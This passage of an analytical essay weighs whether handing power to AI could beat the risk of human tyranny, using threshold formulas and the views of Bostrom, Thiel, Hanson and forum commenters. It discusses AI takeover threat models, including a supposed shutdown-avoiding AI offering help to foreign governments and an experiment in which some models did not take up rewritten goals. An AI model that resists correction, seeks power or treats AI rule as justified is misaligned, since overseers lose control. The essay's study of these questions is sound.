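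*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes this difficulty when discussing how the United States could guarantee that its AI would not help trample other states. Because AI helps build newer AI, the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. That would probably mean suppressing developers' ability to change the systems' goals, an ability many people consider essential for preventing accidents. The same technique could lock in malicious principles.

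Menon and colleagues saw a crude version of the problem when they let an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, perhaps because they did not notice the change. GPT and Gemini models switched, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift well may also lack corrigibility.

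Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution that can change only in a few approved ways, such as through voting or moral reflection. An AI might prevent coups and guarantee elections, for example, but leave every other law to the voters. Hanson fears that any central power strong enough to protect deliberation is also strong enough to end it. His fear seems justified, because the AI would have to decide what counted as a fair election. If it concluded that most voters had been misled, it could ignore the result while believing it was protecting democracy.

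### Handing over power with a way back

People could try to keep a handover revocable, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends. Another commenter on Davidson's note proposed a "guardian" AI that would serve as one branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which humans could renew its term, choose a different model or abolish the post. When the commenter asked Claude about the idea, its replies favoured a temporary role and an eventual return of power to humans, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it held the post.

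An expiry date on AI rule works only if the AI accepts it or humans can enforce it. Enforcement would require separate AI systems, control over data centres and power stations, and enough people who still knew how to govern, which few would after 50 years of AI rule. Regular practice, such as returning one ministry to human management each year, would help.

Humans would also have to want power back when the AI's term ended. An AI that provided most of their news and advice could influence that decision without breaking any rule. An emergency near the end of the term would give it a respectable reason to ask for ten more years, and MacAskill's escape velocity could begin with that extension as easily as under a dictator. By the end of the term, the AI in office might also be a much newer system than the one people had approved.

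The right to dismiss the AI is a source of power. If one president held it alone, a would-be tyrant in that office could threaten to replace the AI with one that obeyed him. If every country had to agree to a dismissal, the AI would need only one ally to stay in office. Requiring the agreement of, for example, three of five independent bodies would avoid both problems, though an AI or a tyrant could still try to win over three of them.

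Partial handovers are much easier to reverse. A city that lets AI run its buses can take them back within weeks. Once AI commands the army, people can regain control only if the AI agrees or they have kept another force strong enough to compel it.

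## How the estimates set the threshold for AI succession

If humans could never take power back, handing it to AI would be a choice between two gambles, each of which can go well or fail. Let p be the probability of a catastrophic value failure, g the value of the future if no such failure happens, and b its value if one does. All values are shares of attainable value, so 1 is the best feasible future and 0 an empty one. With H for human control and A for AI succession, the expected values are

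Human control: V = (1 − pH) × gH + pH × bH

AI succession: VA = (1 − pA) × gA + pA × bA

Succession is the better gamble when VA is greater than V. We can also write VA as gA − pA × (gA − bA), so succession is better when

pA < (gA − V) / (gA − bA)

The right-hand side is the succession threshold. Its numerator is how much better a successful succession would be than the average result of human control. Its denominator is the difference in value between a successful succession and a failed one. If gA is below V, the numerator is negative and even a perfectly safe succession would be a mistake. This could happen if the AI rulers were kind but unambitious and left most of the galaxies empty.

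Suppose a good future is worth 0.5 whether humans or AIs run it, a failed AI succession produces a galaxy of paperclips worth 0, and human control can fail only through stable tyranny.

| Value of the future under tyranny (bH) | Chance of tyranny (pH) | Value of human control (V) | Succession threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
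| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If a tyranny keeps a little value, AI succession is worth choosing only if it is less likely to fail than human control. Someone who puts the risk of failure under AI succession at 18% should then prefer human control, even though human control is slightly more likely to fail. If the tyranny is cruel enough to have a value of −0.5, succession is the better choice even when it is nearly twice as likely to fail.

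### Why severity counts as much as probability

Each extra percentage point of pH raises the threshold by (gH − bH) / (gA − bA) points, which is the loss from a human failure divided by the loss from an AI failure. This slope is 0.8 when tyranny keeps 0.1 of the value, 1 when it keeps none, and 2 when it is worth −0.5. In the last case, raising pH from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60.

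When gH and gA are equal, the threshold is pH multiplied by the slope, so doubling the loss from tyranny has the same effect as doubling its probability. But a probability cannot exceed 1, while some moral views allow a future to be almost indefinitely bad. If tyranny had a value of −2 and a 20% chance of occurring, V would be 0 and the threshold would be 1. If tyranny were any worse, AI succession would be preferable to human control even if it were certain to produce a galaxy of paperclips.

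A rule based only on probability ignores how bad each catastrophe would be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses one such rule, Maxipok, which is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If stable tyranny and a paperclip galaxy both count as existential catastrophes, the threshold under Maxipok is 0.20 whenever pH is 0.2, however cruel the tyranny. Forethought argues against the rule, partly because futures that avoid catastrophe may differ greatly in value.

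### AI takeover as a failure of human control

People who try to keep power may still lose it to AI by accident, so pH has to include that risk. If human control has a 12% chance of ending in a tyranny worth −0.5 and another 8% chance of ending in takeover by an AI with worthless aims, the average value of a failure is (0.12 × −0.5 + 0.08 × 0) / 0.20, or −0.3, and the threshold is 0.32. Without the accidental takeovers, the threshold would be 0.24.

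The two AI risks are also connected, because an AI that would make a bad successor might seize power whether or not anyone offered it. Let s be the share of such AI systems that would take over anyway. Human control then protects against only the remaining 1 − s of them. With the same 12% chance of tyranny, succession is better when

pA < 0.12 × 1 / (0.5 × (1 − s))

If the loss from tyranny is 1 and the loss from bad AI is 0.5, the threshold is 0.24 when s is 0 and 0.48 when s is 0.5. The threshold rises with s because refusing to hand over power is worth less when AI can take it without permission. People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which suggests that s is well below 1 for current systems, but s would probably rise as AI became more capable.

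### Handing over now or later

A pA below the threshold shows only that handing over now is better than keeping power for good. Handing over later might be better than either. Suppose each further year of human control carries a chance h that humans lock in a failed future, and that a year of research lowers pA by d. Waiting one year and then handing over is worth

(1 − h) × (VA + d × (gA − bA)) + h × bH

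This is more than VA, the value of succession now, when

(1 − h) × d × (gA − bA) > h × (VA − bH)

The left side is the gain from safer AI if humans are still free to hand over power in a year. The right side is the expected loss if a tyrant takes power or some other lasting failure happens before then.

Suppose a successful AI succession would be worth 0.5 (gA), a failed one would be worth 0 (bA), the AI's risk of failure is 30% (pA), and the risk of human failure during a year of waiting is 2% (h). Succession now then has an expected value of 0.35. If a human failure would be worth 0, waiting is better when a year of research cuts the AI's risk by more than about 1.4 percentage points (d > 0.014), to below 28.6%. If a human failure would be worth −0.5, the cut must exceed about 3.5 points (d > 0.035), to below 26.5%.

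People who agree on every probability can still set different thresholds for AI succession, depending on how bad they expect tyranny to be. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, so that d is 0.03 in the first year and smaller after that. A person who thinks tyranny is no worse than an empty future should wait six years, until the risk has fallen to about 16%. A person who expects a cruel tyranny should hand over control at once, accepting a 30% risk.

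A yearly risk of 2% would reach 20% after about 11 years, so the earlier figure of 0.2 for pH fits this example only if the danger from human rulers then passes. Safeguards against coups could also make waiting less risky. If the feared outcome is a cruel tyranny, halving h to 1% would cut the safety progress needed from 0.035 to 0.017 a year. But a badly designed pause could raise h. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism, and that a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups. If a pause doubled h to 4%, the progress needed in the same case would rise to about 0.071 a year.

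Bostrom's models are about when to launch superintelligence, which might or might not leave humans in charge. The failure he considers is the death of everyone. His simplest model is a special case of the threshold formula that uses years of life instead of shares of value. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

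Acceptable risk = (1,400 − 40) / 1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be (60 − 40) / 60, or 33%. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, who lose by waiting because they are dying. He cites his 2003 work showing that, if future generations also count, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk, because the galaxies will last far longer than anyone now alive.

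When he lets launch risk fall over time, he finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The longest delays are justified when safety progress is moderately slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He also expects safety to improve fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study, so he favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The same timing would suit a handover as long as the people holding the finished system did not use the pause to seize power, but h would probably be highest during that pause.

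### Keeping the option open

Christiano prefers aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would make a good successor, because people with aligned AI could still hand over power later, whereas a handover now might leave them no further choice. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. An AI could therefore meet this standard and still be a worse choice than waiting.

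A comment on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the same point, that humans who kept control could always later create AI with the preferences they wanted. This option raises gH in the formula. Suppose that, if things went well, succession would be worth 0.5 and human control without a later handover would be worth 0.15, in line with Shlegeris and Greenblatt's guess. Suppose also that failure on either side would be worth 0. With pH at 0.2, the threshold is 0.76. If humans who kept control were certain to hand over once they could do so safely, gH would rise to 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.20. With an even chance of a handover, the threshold would be 0.48.

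Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would hand over power to AI later. He argues that people tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors left for AI to correct will be the ones they most resist correcting. He also notes that keeping power in human hands can be irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. His objection weakens the argument for keeping control but doesn't defeat it, because even a modest chance that people would hand over later adds some value to keeping control, and they might need the time to find out which AI is fit to rule.

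However, option value does little against tyranny. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same objection to the claim that humanity should avoid extinction so that it can decide later whether to continue. It argues that the people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the will to end them. It quotes Lukas Gloor's observation that if wise and modest altruists come to control the future, most bad outcomes have already been avoided. Similarly, a dictator's subjects could not choose to hand control to AI, and the dictator probably wouldn't.

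The option therefore raises gH but leaves bH unchanged and lowers pH only if people use it in time. It can counter the argument for succession that AI would run a good future better than humans would, but not the argument that humans might run a terrible one. The 0.40 threshold for cruel tyranny is already based on the assumption that a successful human future is as good as a successful succession.

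### How far the guesses move the answer

All these inputs are guesses, and reasonable changes to them can reverse the decision. Davidson's 10% chance of human takeover could mean a 1% or a 6% chance of stable tyranny, depending on how many takeovers last. With the other inputs from the first table unchanged, a 1% chance puts the threshold between 0.8% and 2%, and a 6% chance puts it between 4.8% and 12%. The table's thresholds of 16% to 60% therefore require a much higher chance of tyranny than most published estimates suggest, or a larger contribution from other human failures such as accidental AI takeover.

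The value of success matters at least as much. If pH is 0.2, failures are worth 0 and success under human control is worth 0.5, then human control is worth 0.40. The threshold is then 0 if a successful succession is worth 0.4, 0.20 if it is worth 0.5, and 0.33 if it is worth 0.6. Nobody can estimate the value of a galactic civilization precisely enough to choose between these thresholds.

The threshold is especially sensitive to the estimates when both futures are worth little. Bentham's Bulldog's upper limits are 0.01 for a future under human control and 0.1 for one run on a compromise between moral views. If a failed succession is worth 0, the threshold is 0.90. If it is worth −0.05, perhaps because the AI's workers suffer, the threshold is 0.60, and at −0.5 it is 0.15. He would not accept a 90% risk, because he wants strong evidence that the AI is aligned before any handover. That is consistent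 with his figures if waiting loses little value, as he seems to believe. He expects that within 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead.

Better evidence about AI would help us estimate pA, but perhaps not as precisely as a threshold requires. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system with a risk r of catastrophe fails each test with probability r. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Suppose we initially think the two are equally likely, and the system passes five tests in a row while its risk stays the same. The chance of five passes is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the risk is 10%, and 0.8⁵, or 33%, if it is 20%, so we should still put a 36% probability on the higher risk. If the two possible risks were 10% and 50%, five passes would leave only a 5% probability that the risk was 50%.

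Bostrom concludes that decision-makers should adopt a policy that responds to test results instead of choosing a launch date. Under such a policy, they would launch early if systems kept passing and delay if systems kept failing. A policy for succession could also respond to signs of growing tyranny, though anyone acting on those signs would need to know whether the tyranny also made the AI less trustworthy.

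Overestimating the threshold is worse than underestimating it, because people who underestimate it keep control for another year and can recalculate, while people who overestimate it may hand over power permanently. Those who exaggerate the dangers of human rule are also the most likely to hand over power, so a calculated threshold should have a wide safety margin. Someone whose estimates of the threshold range from 10% to 40% should want pA well below 10% before a permanent handover, unless waiting is also very dangerous. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

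### Objections to deciding by expected value

One extreme guess can determine the result of an expected value calculation. On the moral view that puts the worst feasible future at −10,000, human control with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading there would be worth about 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, even if it otherwise went well, so a guaranteed galaxy of paperclips would be better. Few people would give up everything humans might achieve to avoid so small a risk. The calculation also depends on AI being less likely than humans to produce the same outcome. If AI rule had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, the threshold would fall to 0, so the decision would depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

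One response is to replace expected value with a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people who care most about the long-term future should use such a rule, and finds that the rule sometimes recommends hastening human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this result discredits the moral views that, combined with the rule, lead to it.

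A simple rule of this kind takes the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, so a 0.8 chance of a good result counts as 0.64. When a human failure is worth −0.5 and pH is 0.2, human control scores −0.5 + 0.64 × 1, or 0.14, and succession scores (1 − pA)² × 0.5. Squaring raises the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.47. When a human failure is worth 0.1, squaring barely lowers the threshold from 0.16.

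A cautious person would therefore try to avoid whichever failure they consider worst, which for many people is a cruel tyranny, and that doesn't always mean keeping power. Bostrom's results differ because everyone's death is the worst outcome in his models. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Adding this kind of risk aversion to his models makes the best launch dates later.

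Another objection is that nobody has the right to take such a gamble for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He hasn't tested this, but it is plausible enough to cast doubt on a calculation in which far higher risks count as acceptable for them. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does say that his analysis implies no particular policy by itself, but Häggström considers this kind of disclaimer inadequate and says Bostrom must take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first.

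A consent requirement makes even more sense for a permanent transfer of power. It would guard against a small group that had calculated a high threshold and acted on it, which would itself be a kind of human takeover. But a majority that relied on AI for its information might not be giving informed consent. A tyrant would not ask his subjects for consent, so people who feared tyranny would have to seek agreement in advance, for example by voting on the conditions under which they would accept a handover. Future people and digital minds could not vote, although they would bear most of the consequences.

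A further difficulty is that losing self-government might matter even if AI ruled well. One could try to include this loss in the calculation by subtracting 0.1 from gA, bA and the value of tyranny. If tyranny was originally worth −0.5, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.24. If it was originally worth 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.16 to 0, so no risk from AI is acceptable.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people have an inalienable right to decide matters they barely understand. He points out that children can't vote, that nobody thinks developing cancer treatments requires a public vote, and that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make Carlsen play worse. But patients and doctors both want to cure the cancer, and the amateur and Carlsen both want Carlsen to win. A ruling AI would also choose civilization's goals, which people disagree about and may think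 they are entitled to choose for themselves.

People who regard self-government as a right would say that anyone who values it at 0.1, or at any other number, misunderstands it. They would hold that a lower pA could never by itself justify a handover, though it might reasonably persuade citizens to vote for one. They would also object to stable tyranny because it denies people self-government, and could support risky measures to prevent it, including giving AI limited powers that humans could take back.

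## Fear of human tyranny as a reason to accept misaligned AI

Fear of human tyranny leads people to quite different conclusions about AI. Four claims in particular sound alike:

- Measures against AI risk would create a tyranny worse than the risk.
- Rule by an AI would be better than rule by the humans likely to control it.
- AI should have values of its own, so that nobody can simply command it.
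- Human extinction would be better than torture under a despot.

People can hold one of these views and reject the others. Someone who wants AI to refuse a dictator's orders may be appalled by the idea of an AI ruler, and someone who would rather die than live in a torture state may still want strict controls on AI. It also matters whether they think AI could be dangerously misaligned. Someone who would knowingly accept more of that danger to avoid tyranny is trading one risk for another, but someone who sees no such danger doesn't think they are giving anything up.

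### Tyranny as the price of safety

The investor Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has made the best-known version of the claim that safety measures could bring tyranny. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, he described the danger as the Antichrist of Christian prophecy, which he pictures as a one-world state or its ruler. He admires two stories from the early 1900s about such a figure, but neither explains convincingly how the Antichrist takes over. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supply the explanation, because people frightened enough of the end of the world might accept any government that promised to prevent it. To stop dangerous AI, he says, that government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

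One of his targets is Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers the possibility that some technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments became much better at preventive policing and at governing the world together. In one of Bostrom's imaginary histories, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Thiel says we should worry about both dangers but be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to think harder about a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is large. The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* reports that in 2025 he called the one-world totalitarian state "another type of a bad singularity". *EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary of his views, connects this fear to AI: he thinks a world state would stagnate, and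 that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Thiel doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, and told his interviewer that an AI might "go mad" even under a world government. But he thinks a society without growth would turn nasty and autocratic, and that holding back dangerous technologies is more dangerous than developing them.

Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes the same complaint without the theology, warning that fear of AI "accelerates the concentration of authority", though it also says that powerful technologies can do real harm. A comment on the forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* describes how this worry could divide people who take AI risk seriously. Those who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% have been natural allies of those who put it above 80%, but the commenter thinks regulation strict enough to satisfy the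 more pessimistic group has "a significant chance" of leading to a totalitarian catastrophe.

Suppose strict regulation would remove nine tenths of the AI risk but add a 15% risk of permanent tyranny, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad.

If the AI risk is 80%: total risk with regulation ≈ 8% + 15% = 23%

If the AI risk is 10%: total risk with regulation ≈ 1% + 15% = 16%

The pessimist should support the regulation and the optimist should oppose it, even though they agree about its effects. For the optimist, the regulation is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than nine percentage points.

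Nobody has a good estimate of that number. A ban on training the most powerful models could be enforced without monitoring keystrokes, because training them takes large data centres that inspectors can find. This might change if researchers learned to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Temporary restrictions also don't always become permanent. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it. Other moratoriums have turned into lasting bans, but a lasting ban on one technology is far less than a one-world state.

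### People who doubt the danger from AI

Robin Hanson shares Thiel's fear of world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that one might "rot, commit civilizational suicide", or stop people from settling space. In *AI Risk Again*, written after ChatGPT alarmed many people, he objects to the "centralized controls" that slowing AI might require.

However, Hanson thinks a sudden AI takeover is very unlikely, so he is not accepting a serious risk of misaligned AI to avoid tyranny. For a sudden takeover to happen, one small AI project would have to make a discovery that let it outgrow the rest of the world combined, and keep every rival from using it. Its AI would also have to turn against its owners without their tests revealing the change in time. Hanson expects AI projects to remain small compared with the world economy, as companies are now. Owners already lose some money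 to self-serving managers, and he thinks future humans could tolerate losing two or four times as much to AI. An occasional AI project might escape control, but that would be like a coup in one company.

Hanson has also argued that people hold AI to an unfair standard. He regards AI as another kind of descendant. Nobody expects to control the values of their great-grandchildren or to win every conflict with them, so he asks why we should demand this of AI. Someone who accepts this comparison has less reason to fear misaligned AI. A reader of his blog saw a tension between his worry about a badly motivated world government and his calm about badly motivated AI. Hanson replied that he separates the risks any descendants might pose from the risks peculiar to AI, and that there are few of the second kind.

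Effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, also warn that safety rules would put AI in a few hands. Many of them think the danger from AI itself is exaggerated, so their position, too, rests more on a forecast than on a willingness to accept misaligned AI to avoid tyranny. Evidence that AI can escape control, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, bears directly on their view and on Hanson's argument, but it wouldn't persuade someone who already expects AI to escape and prefers that to a human tyrant.

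### Choosing the AI, or choosing extinction

The wish for an AI ruler can be fairly mild. The commenter on Davidson's note who proposed a guardian AI with a fixed term has long worried about AI risk, and described "muttering 'Claude for President'" when frustrated with government. The commenter had in mind a model that already behaves well, and wanting such a model to rule is very different from welcoming an AI whose aims nobody knows.

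Another online commenter went much further, writing "I'd go with the paperclips" about a choice between superhuman AI that obeyed the powerful people likely to control it and an AI that turned everyone into paperclips. This person gives humanity only about a one in six chance of avoiding disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, and nearly all of that chance is a future in which AI keeps humans as pets. But the commenter's advice is to build no superintelligence at all, or failing that to delay it, not to build a misaligned one. So even a sincere preference for paperclips over tyrants doesn't show that we should accept misaligned AI, because there may be other options.

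The claim about extinction and torture is narrower. A different commenter on Davidson's note wrote that "AI extinction can be preferable to some humans taking over" if those humans would make you suffer severely. The commenter was not saying that extinction is better than dictatorship in general. Another participant in the same discussion thought almost nothing could be as bad as extinction, but made an exception for futures of endless simulated torture. The two therefore seem to agree about the worst tyrants but disagree about how many tyrants would be that bad.

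### AI that would refuse

The proposal to give AI its own values is the easiest to mistake for accepting misalignment. In the discussion of the coups report, one participant wanted AI to have some notion of a good purpose for itself and to resist anyone who tried to subvert it. The example was a scheme to make a "god-emperor" of whichever engineer got to work first the day after training. As with any value-aligned AI, this would work only if the AI's makers got its values right, so the proposal calls for more work on alignment.

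The participant also proposed training models to refuse harmful requests from the start, so that no unrestrained version ever existed. During development, companies often produce a "helpful-only" model, which tries to carry out any request because nobody has yet trained it to refuse harmful ones. Whoever controlled a very capable model of this kind could use it to do harm, and it would not refuse. Someone else thought the proposal plausible, and added that a company that needed an unrestrained model for a safety test could make one and delete it afterwards.

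A third participant objected that an AI with values of its own would probably "start straight away with a takeover", since many people would always disagree with its values and it could not enforce them otherwise. But the AI would need a takeover only if it wanted to impose its values on everyone. It could refuse to take part in tyranny without seizing power, just as a doctor can refuse to help with torture without running the hospital. The objection does apply to an AI meant to prevent all tyranny, because it would have to overpower governments to do that.

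### The argument from tyranny

The argument for accepting misaligned AI has four premises.

1. If AI stays under human command, tyranny is likely.
2. Tyranny would be about as bad as rule by misaligned AI, or worse.
3. Accepting a greater risk of misalignment lowers the chance of tyranny.
4. No other option does better.

If all four are true, a person who wants the best future should accept some additional risk of misalignment. How much depends on the probabilities and values, as with the succession threshold.

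The claim that tyranny is likely goes beyond the published estimates. Davidson's figure for an AI-enabled coup is about 10%, and 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of stable totalitarianism is much lower than Caplan's 5%. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argued that such regimes have been fragile because they need to shield future leaders from foreign ideas to keep them believing in the system, but a state that shuts itself off falls behind its freer rivals. He concluded that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government", because that would remove the rivals, and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. AI that obeyed a dead ruler's wishes might solve it. Caplan's argument gives good reason to fear AI under one person's unchecked command, especially if that person has no rivals, but much less reason to fear human control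 shared among a parliament, courts and several competing states.

The argument could still hold if tyranny were less likely, provided it were bad enough. Davidson argues that we should expect better values from an AI that seized power than from a human who did, which gives some support to the premise that tyranny would be at least as bad as misaligned AI. That premise is much easier to defend if the ruler wants to torture people than if he mostly wants them to praise him.

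### Whether misaligned AI would keep tyrants out

People could accept more misalignment by developing AI hastily, without the work that makes it safe. Suppose that with careful development, AI takes over in 10 of 100 possible futures, human tyrants rule in another 10, and the other 80 go well. Suppose also that haste raises AI takeovers to 25, and that the remaining 75 futures divide between tyranny and success in the same proportion as before.

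| | Careful development | Hasty development |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 10 | 25 |
| A human tyrant rules | 10 | 8.3 |
| The future goes well | 80 | 66.7 |

Haste prevents fewer than two tyrannies but destroys more than 13 good futures, because most of the futures that AI takes over would never have had a tyrant. If a good future is worth 0.5 and an AI takeover is worth 0, haste is better only if tyranny is worth less than −4, which is eight times as far below an empty future as the cruel tyranny in the earlier examples.

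The calculation's assumptions also favor haste. It assumes that hurrying does not make tyranny more common when humans keep control, although a race would leave courts and legislators less time to prepare. It also treats AI takeover and obedience as the only possibilities, but an AI could be reliable enough to run a secret police force and still have its own aims that emerge later. A misaligned AI might even seek out tyrants. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence trying to avoid shutdown could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world.

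Deliberately handing power to AI would protect against tyrants better than haste would, but only if the people likely to become tyrants are among those who give up power. Suppose three of four leading companies give up command of their most powerful systems because their executives don't trust themselves with it. If the fourth keeps an obedient system, only the least scrupulous executive still commands such a system. The three independent AI systems might restrain him if they were willing and strong enough, but nobody could be sure of either if they were misaligned.

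### Whether nothing else would do better

Thiel himself wants another option. In the Hoover Institution interview, he objected to the slogan "one world or none" because it makes world government sound like the only alternative to destruction. He said that asking people whether they prefer the Antichrist or Armageddon makes both sound bad, which encourages them to look for "a third way". For him, this includes preserving nation states and having sceptics of free trade negotiate trade treaties. He offers no detailed plan for AI, but his reasoning doesn't support accepting an AI catastrophe.

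The commenter who wanted Claude for President also looked for alternatives to surveillance by one government. People could let one another's AI systems scan their computers for signs of work on weapons of mass destruction. The systems would report only what crossed an agreed threshold, so no central authority would read everyone's files. The commenter admitted that nobody had yet turned such ideas into a complete plan. It is also unclear what would happen to someone who refused to be scanned, and dealing with refusals might again require some central force.

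Another approach is to let a broad public decide what values AI should have. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. It reported that Republicans and Democrats often agreed on the values the chatbot should follow even though they disagreed about abortion. About 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side. This is encouraging, but the participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk to people, not who should command an army of machines, and no ruler was trying to overturn their decision.

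The commenter who preferred paperclips doubts that any such process could govern a superintelligence, and compares the idea to chimpanzees designing a committee to supervise humans. This is a strong objection, but anyone who accepts it should also doubt that a tyrant could control a superintelligence, which weakens the claim that tyranny is likely.

In the example above, hasty development reduced the number of tyrannies from 10 to 8.3. Safeguards such as audits, divided control and AI that refuses to help with coups would do better even if they prevented only a fifth of the tyrannies, provided they left the number of AI takeovers unchanged. A defender of the argument would have to show that safeguards can't achieve even this, or that they would cause AI takeovers.

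### Why the fear is reasonable

People have long had reason to fear human rulers. People have tortured prisoners for pleasure and revenge, and billions now live under governments they can't remove in a free election. Today's AI developers answer to a few executives and investors, whom the public did not choose and has limited means to restrain. People who distrust them understandably don't find the phrase "aligned AI" reassuring and want to know whom the AI is aligned with.

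Most people could be left without a say even if no one staged a coup. In the discussion of the coups report, one participant pointed out that if a chief executive controlled the most powerful AI, almost everyone on Earth would have no say, and if an elected government controlled it, the same would be true of everyone outside that country. The participant took the limited help that rich countries give to starving and war-torn ones as evidence of how outsiders would fare. People who can vote may also fear the majority. The commenter who preferred paperclips, who is bisexual and remembers the 1980s, thinks a majority might then have voted to "cure" gay and transgender people by rewriting their minds if a machine could have done it.

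The best reply is Davidson's point that a secure ruler could make everyone prosperous while giving up almost nothing. The online writer who answered the paperclip commenter thinks a ruler's goodness would therefore only need to be "just above zero". The writer would not trust a certain AI executive with lunch money but guesses that he would probably produce a very good future if he ruled forever.

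A standard economic model supports part of this reply. In this model, a person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth, so each doubling adds the same amount.

Gain from doubling one's wealth = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Loss from giving away a thousandth of it = −ln(0.999) ≈ 0.001

A ruler who owned a galaxy could give away a thousandth of it and lose about a 700th of the satisfaction that doubling it would add. More worryingly, a participant in the discussion of Davidson's note argued that, under the same model, satisfaction keeps rising with wealth, so no amount makes a person stop wanting more. People in wealthy countries have far more than they need to live on and still don't often share much of it with strangers.

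The model describes a ruler's spending on himself, so it doesn't cover someone who wants to control how others live. The writer who trusted the executive thinks sadistic people are rare, though rule by one could be worse than everyone dying. Even rare sadists might make the average outcome negative. If 98 rulers in 100 would produce a future worth 0.3 and the other two would produce torture, the average falls below zero once each future with torture is worth less than about −14.7. The reply is good evidence about what a typical ruler would do for the people on Earth, but it doesn't show that he would use the rest of the galaxy well, or that we should gamble on getting a typical ruler.

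### Racing to beat a tyrant

Governments and companies also use the fear of tyranny to justify developing AI quickly. They argue that somebody will build superintelligence, that an autocratic rival would use it to dominate the world, and that a democracy must therefore build it first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wants measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

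Fear of losing to an autocracy is reasonable, but these statements don't compare that risk with the risk from one's own AI. Comparing them requires estimating how much racing reduces the rival's chance of winning and how much it raises the risk of AI takeover. Suppose racing lowers the chance that an autocracy gets superintelligence first from 40% to 25%, and that a third of such victories would lead to worldwide tyranny. Racing then lowers the chance of worldwide tyranny by 5 percentage points. If it also raises the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 20%, it makes sense only if tyranny is more than twice as bad as AI takeover.

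The benefit could be even smaller because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, an American victory is not guaranteed, and American haste could make a Chinese victory more likely by provoking China into racing too. An American victory could also empower a dictator at home, and the people who most fear a foreign dictator may worry too little about a domestic one.

### Telling a sincere comparison from a convenient one

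A speaker's interest in an argument doesn't refute it, but it does give listeners a reason to check it. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) examines Thiel's second essay on the Antichrist for the religious journal First Things. Thiel and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination, and cast climate activists and AI safety researchers as his unwitting "legionnaires". Lichtenberg observes that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir sells surveillance technology and benefits from light oversight.

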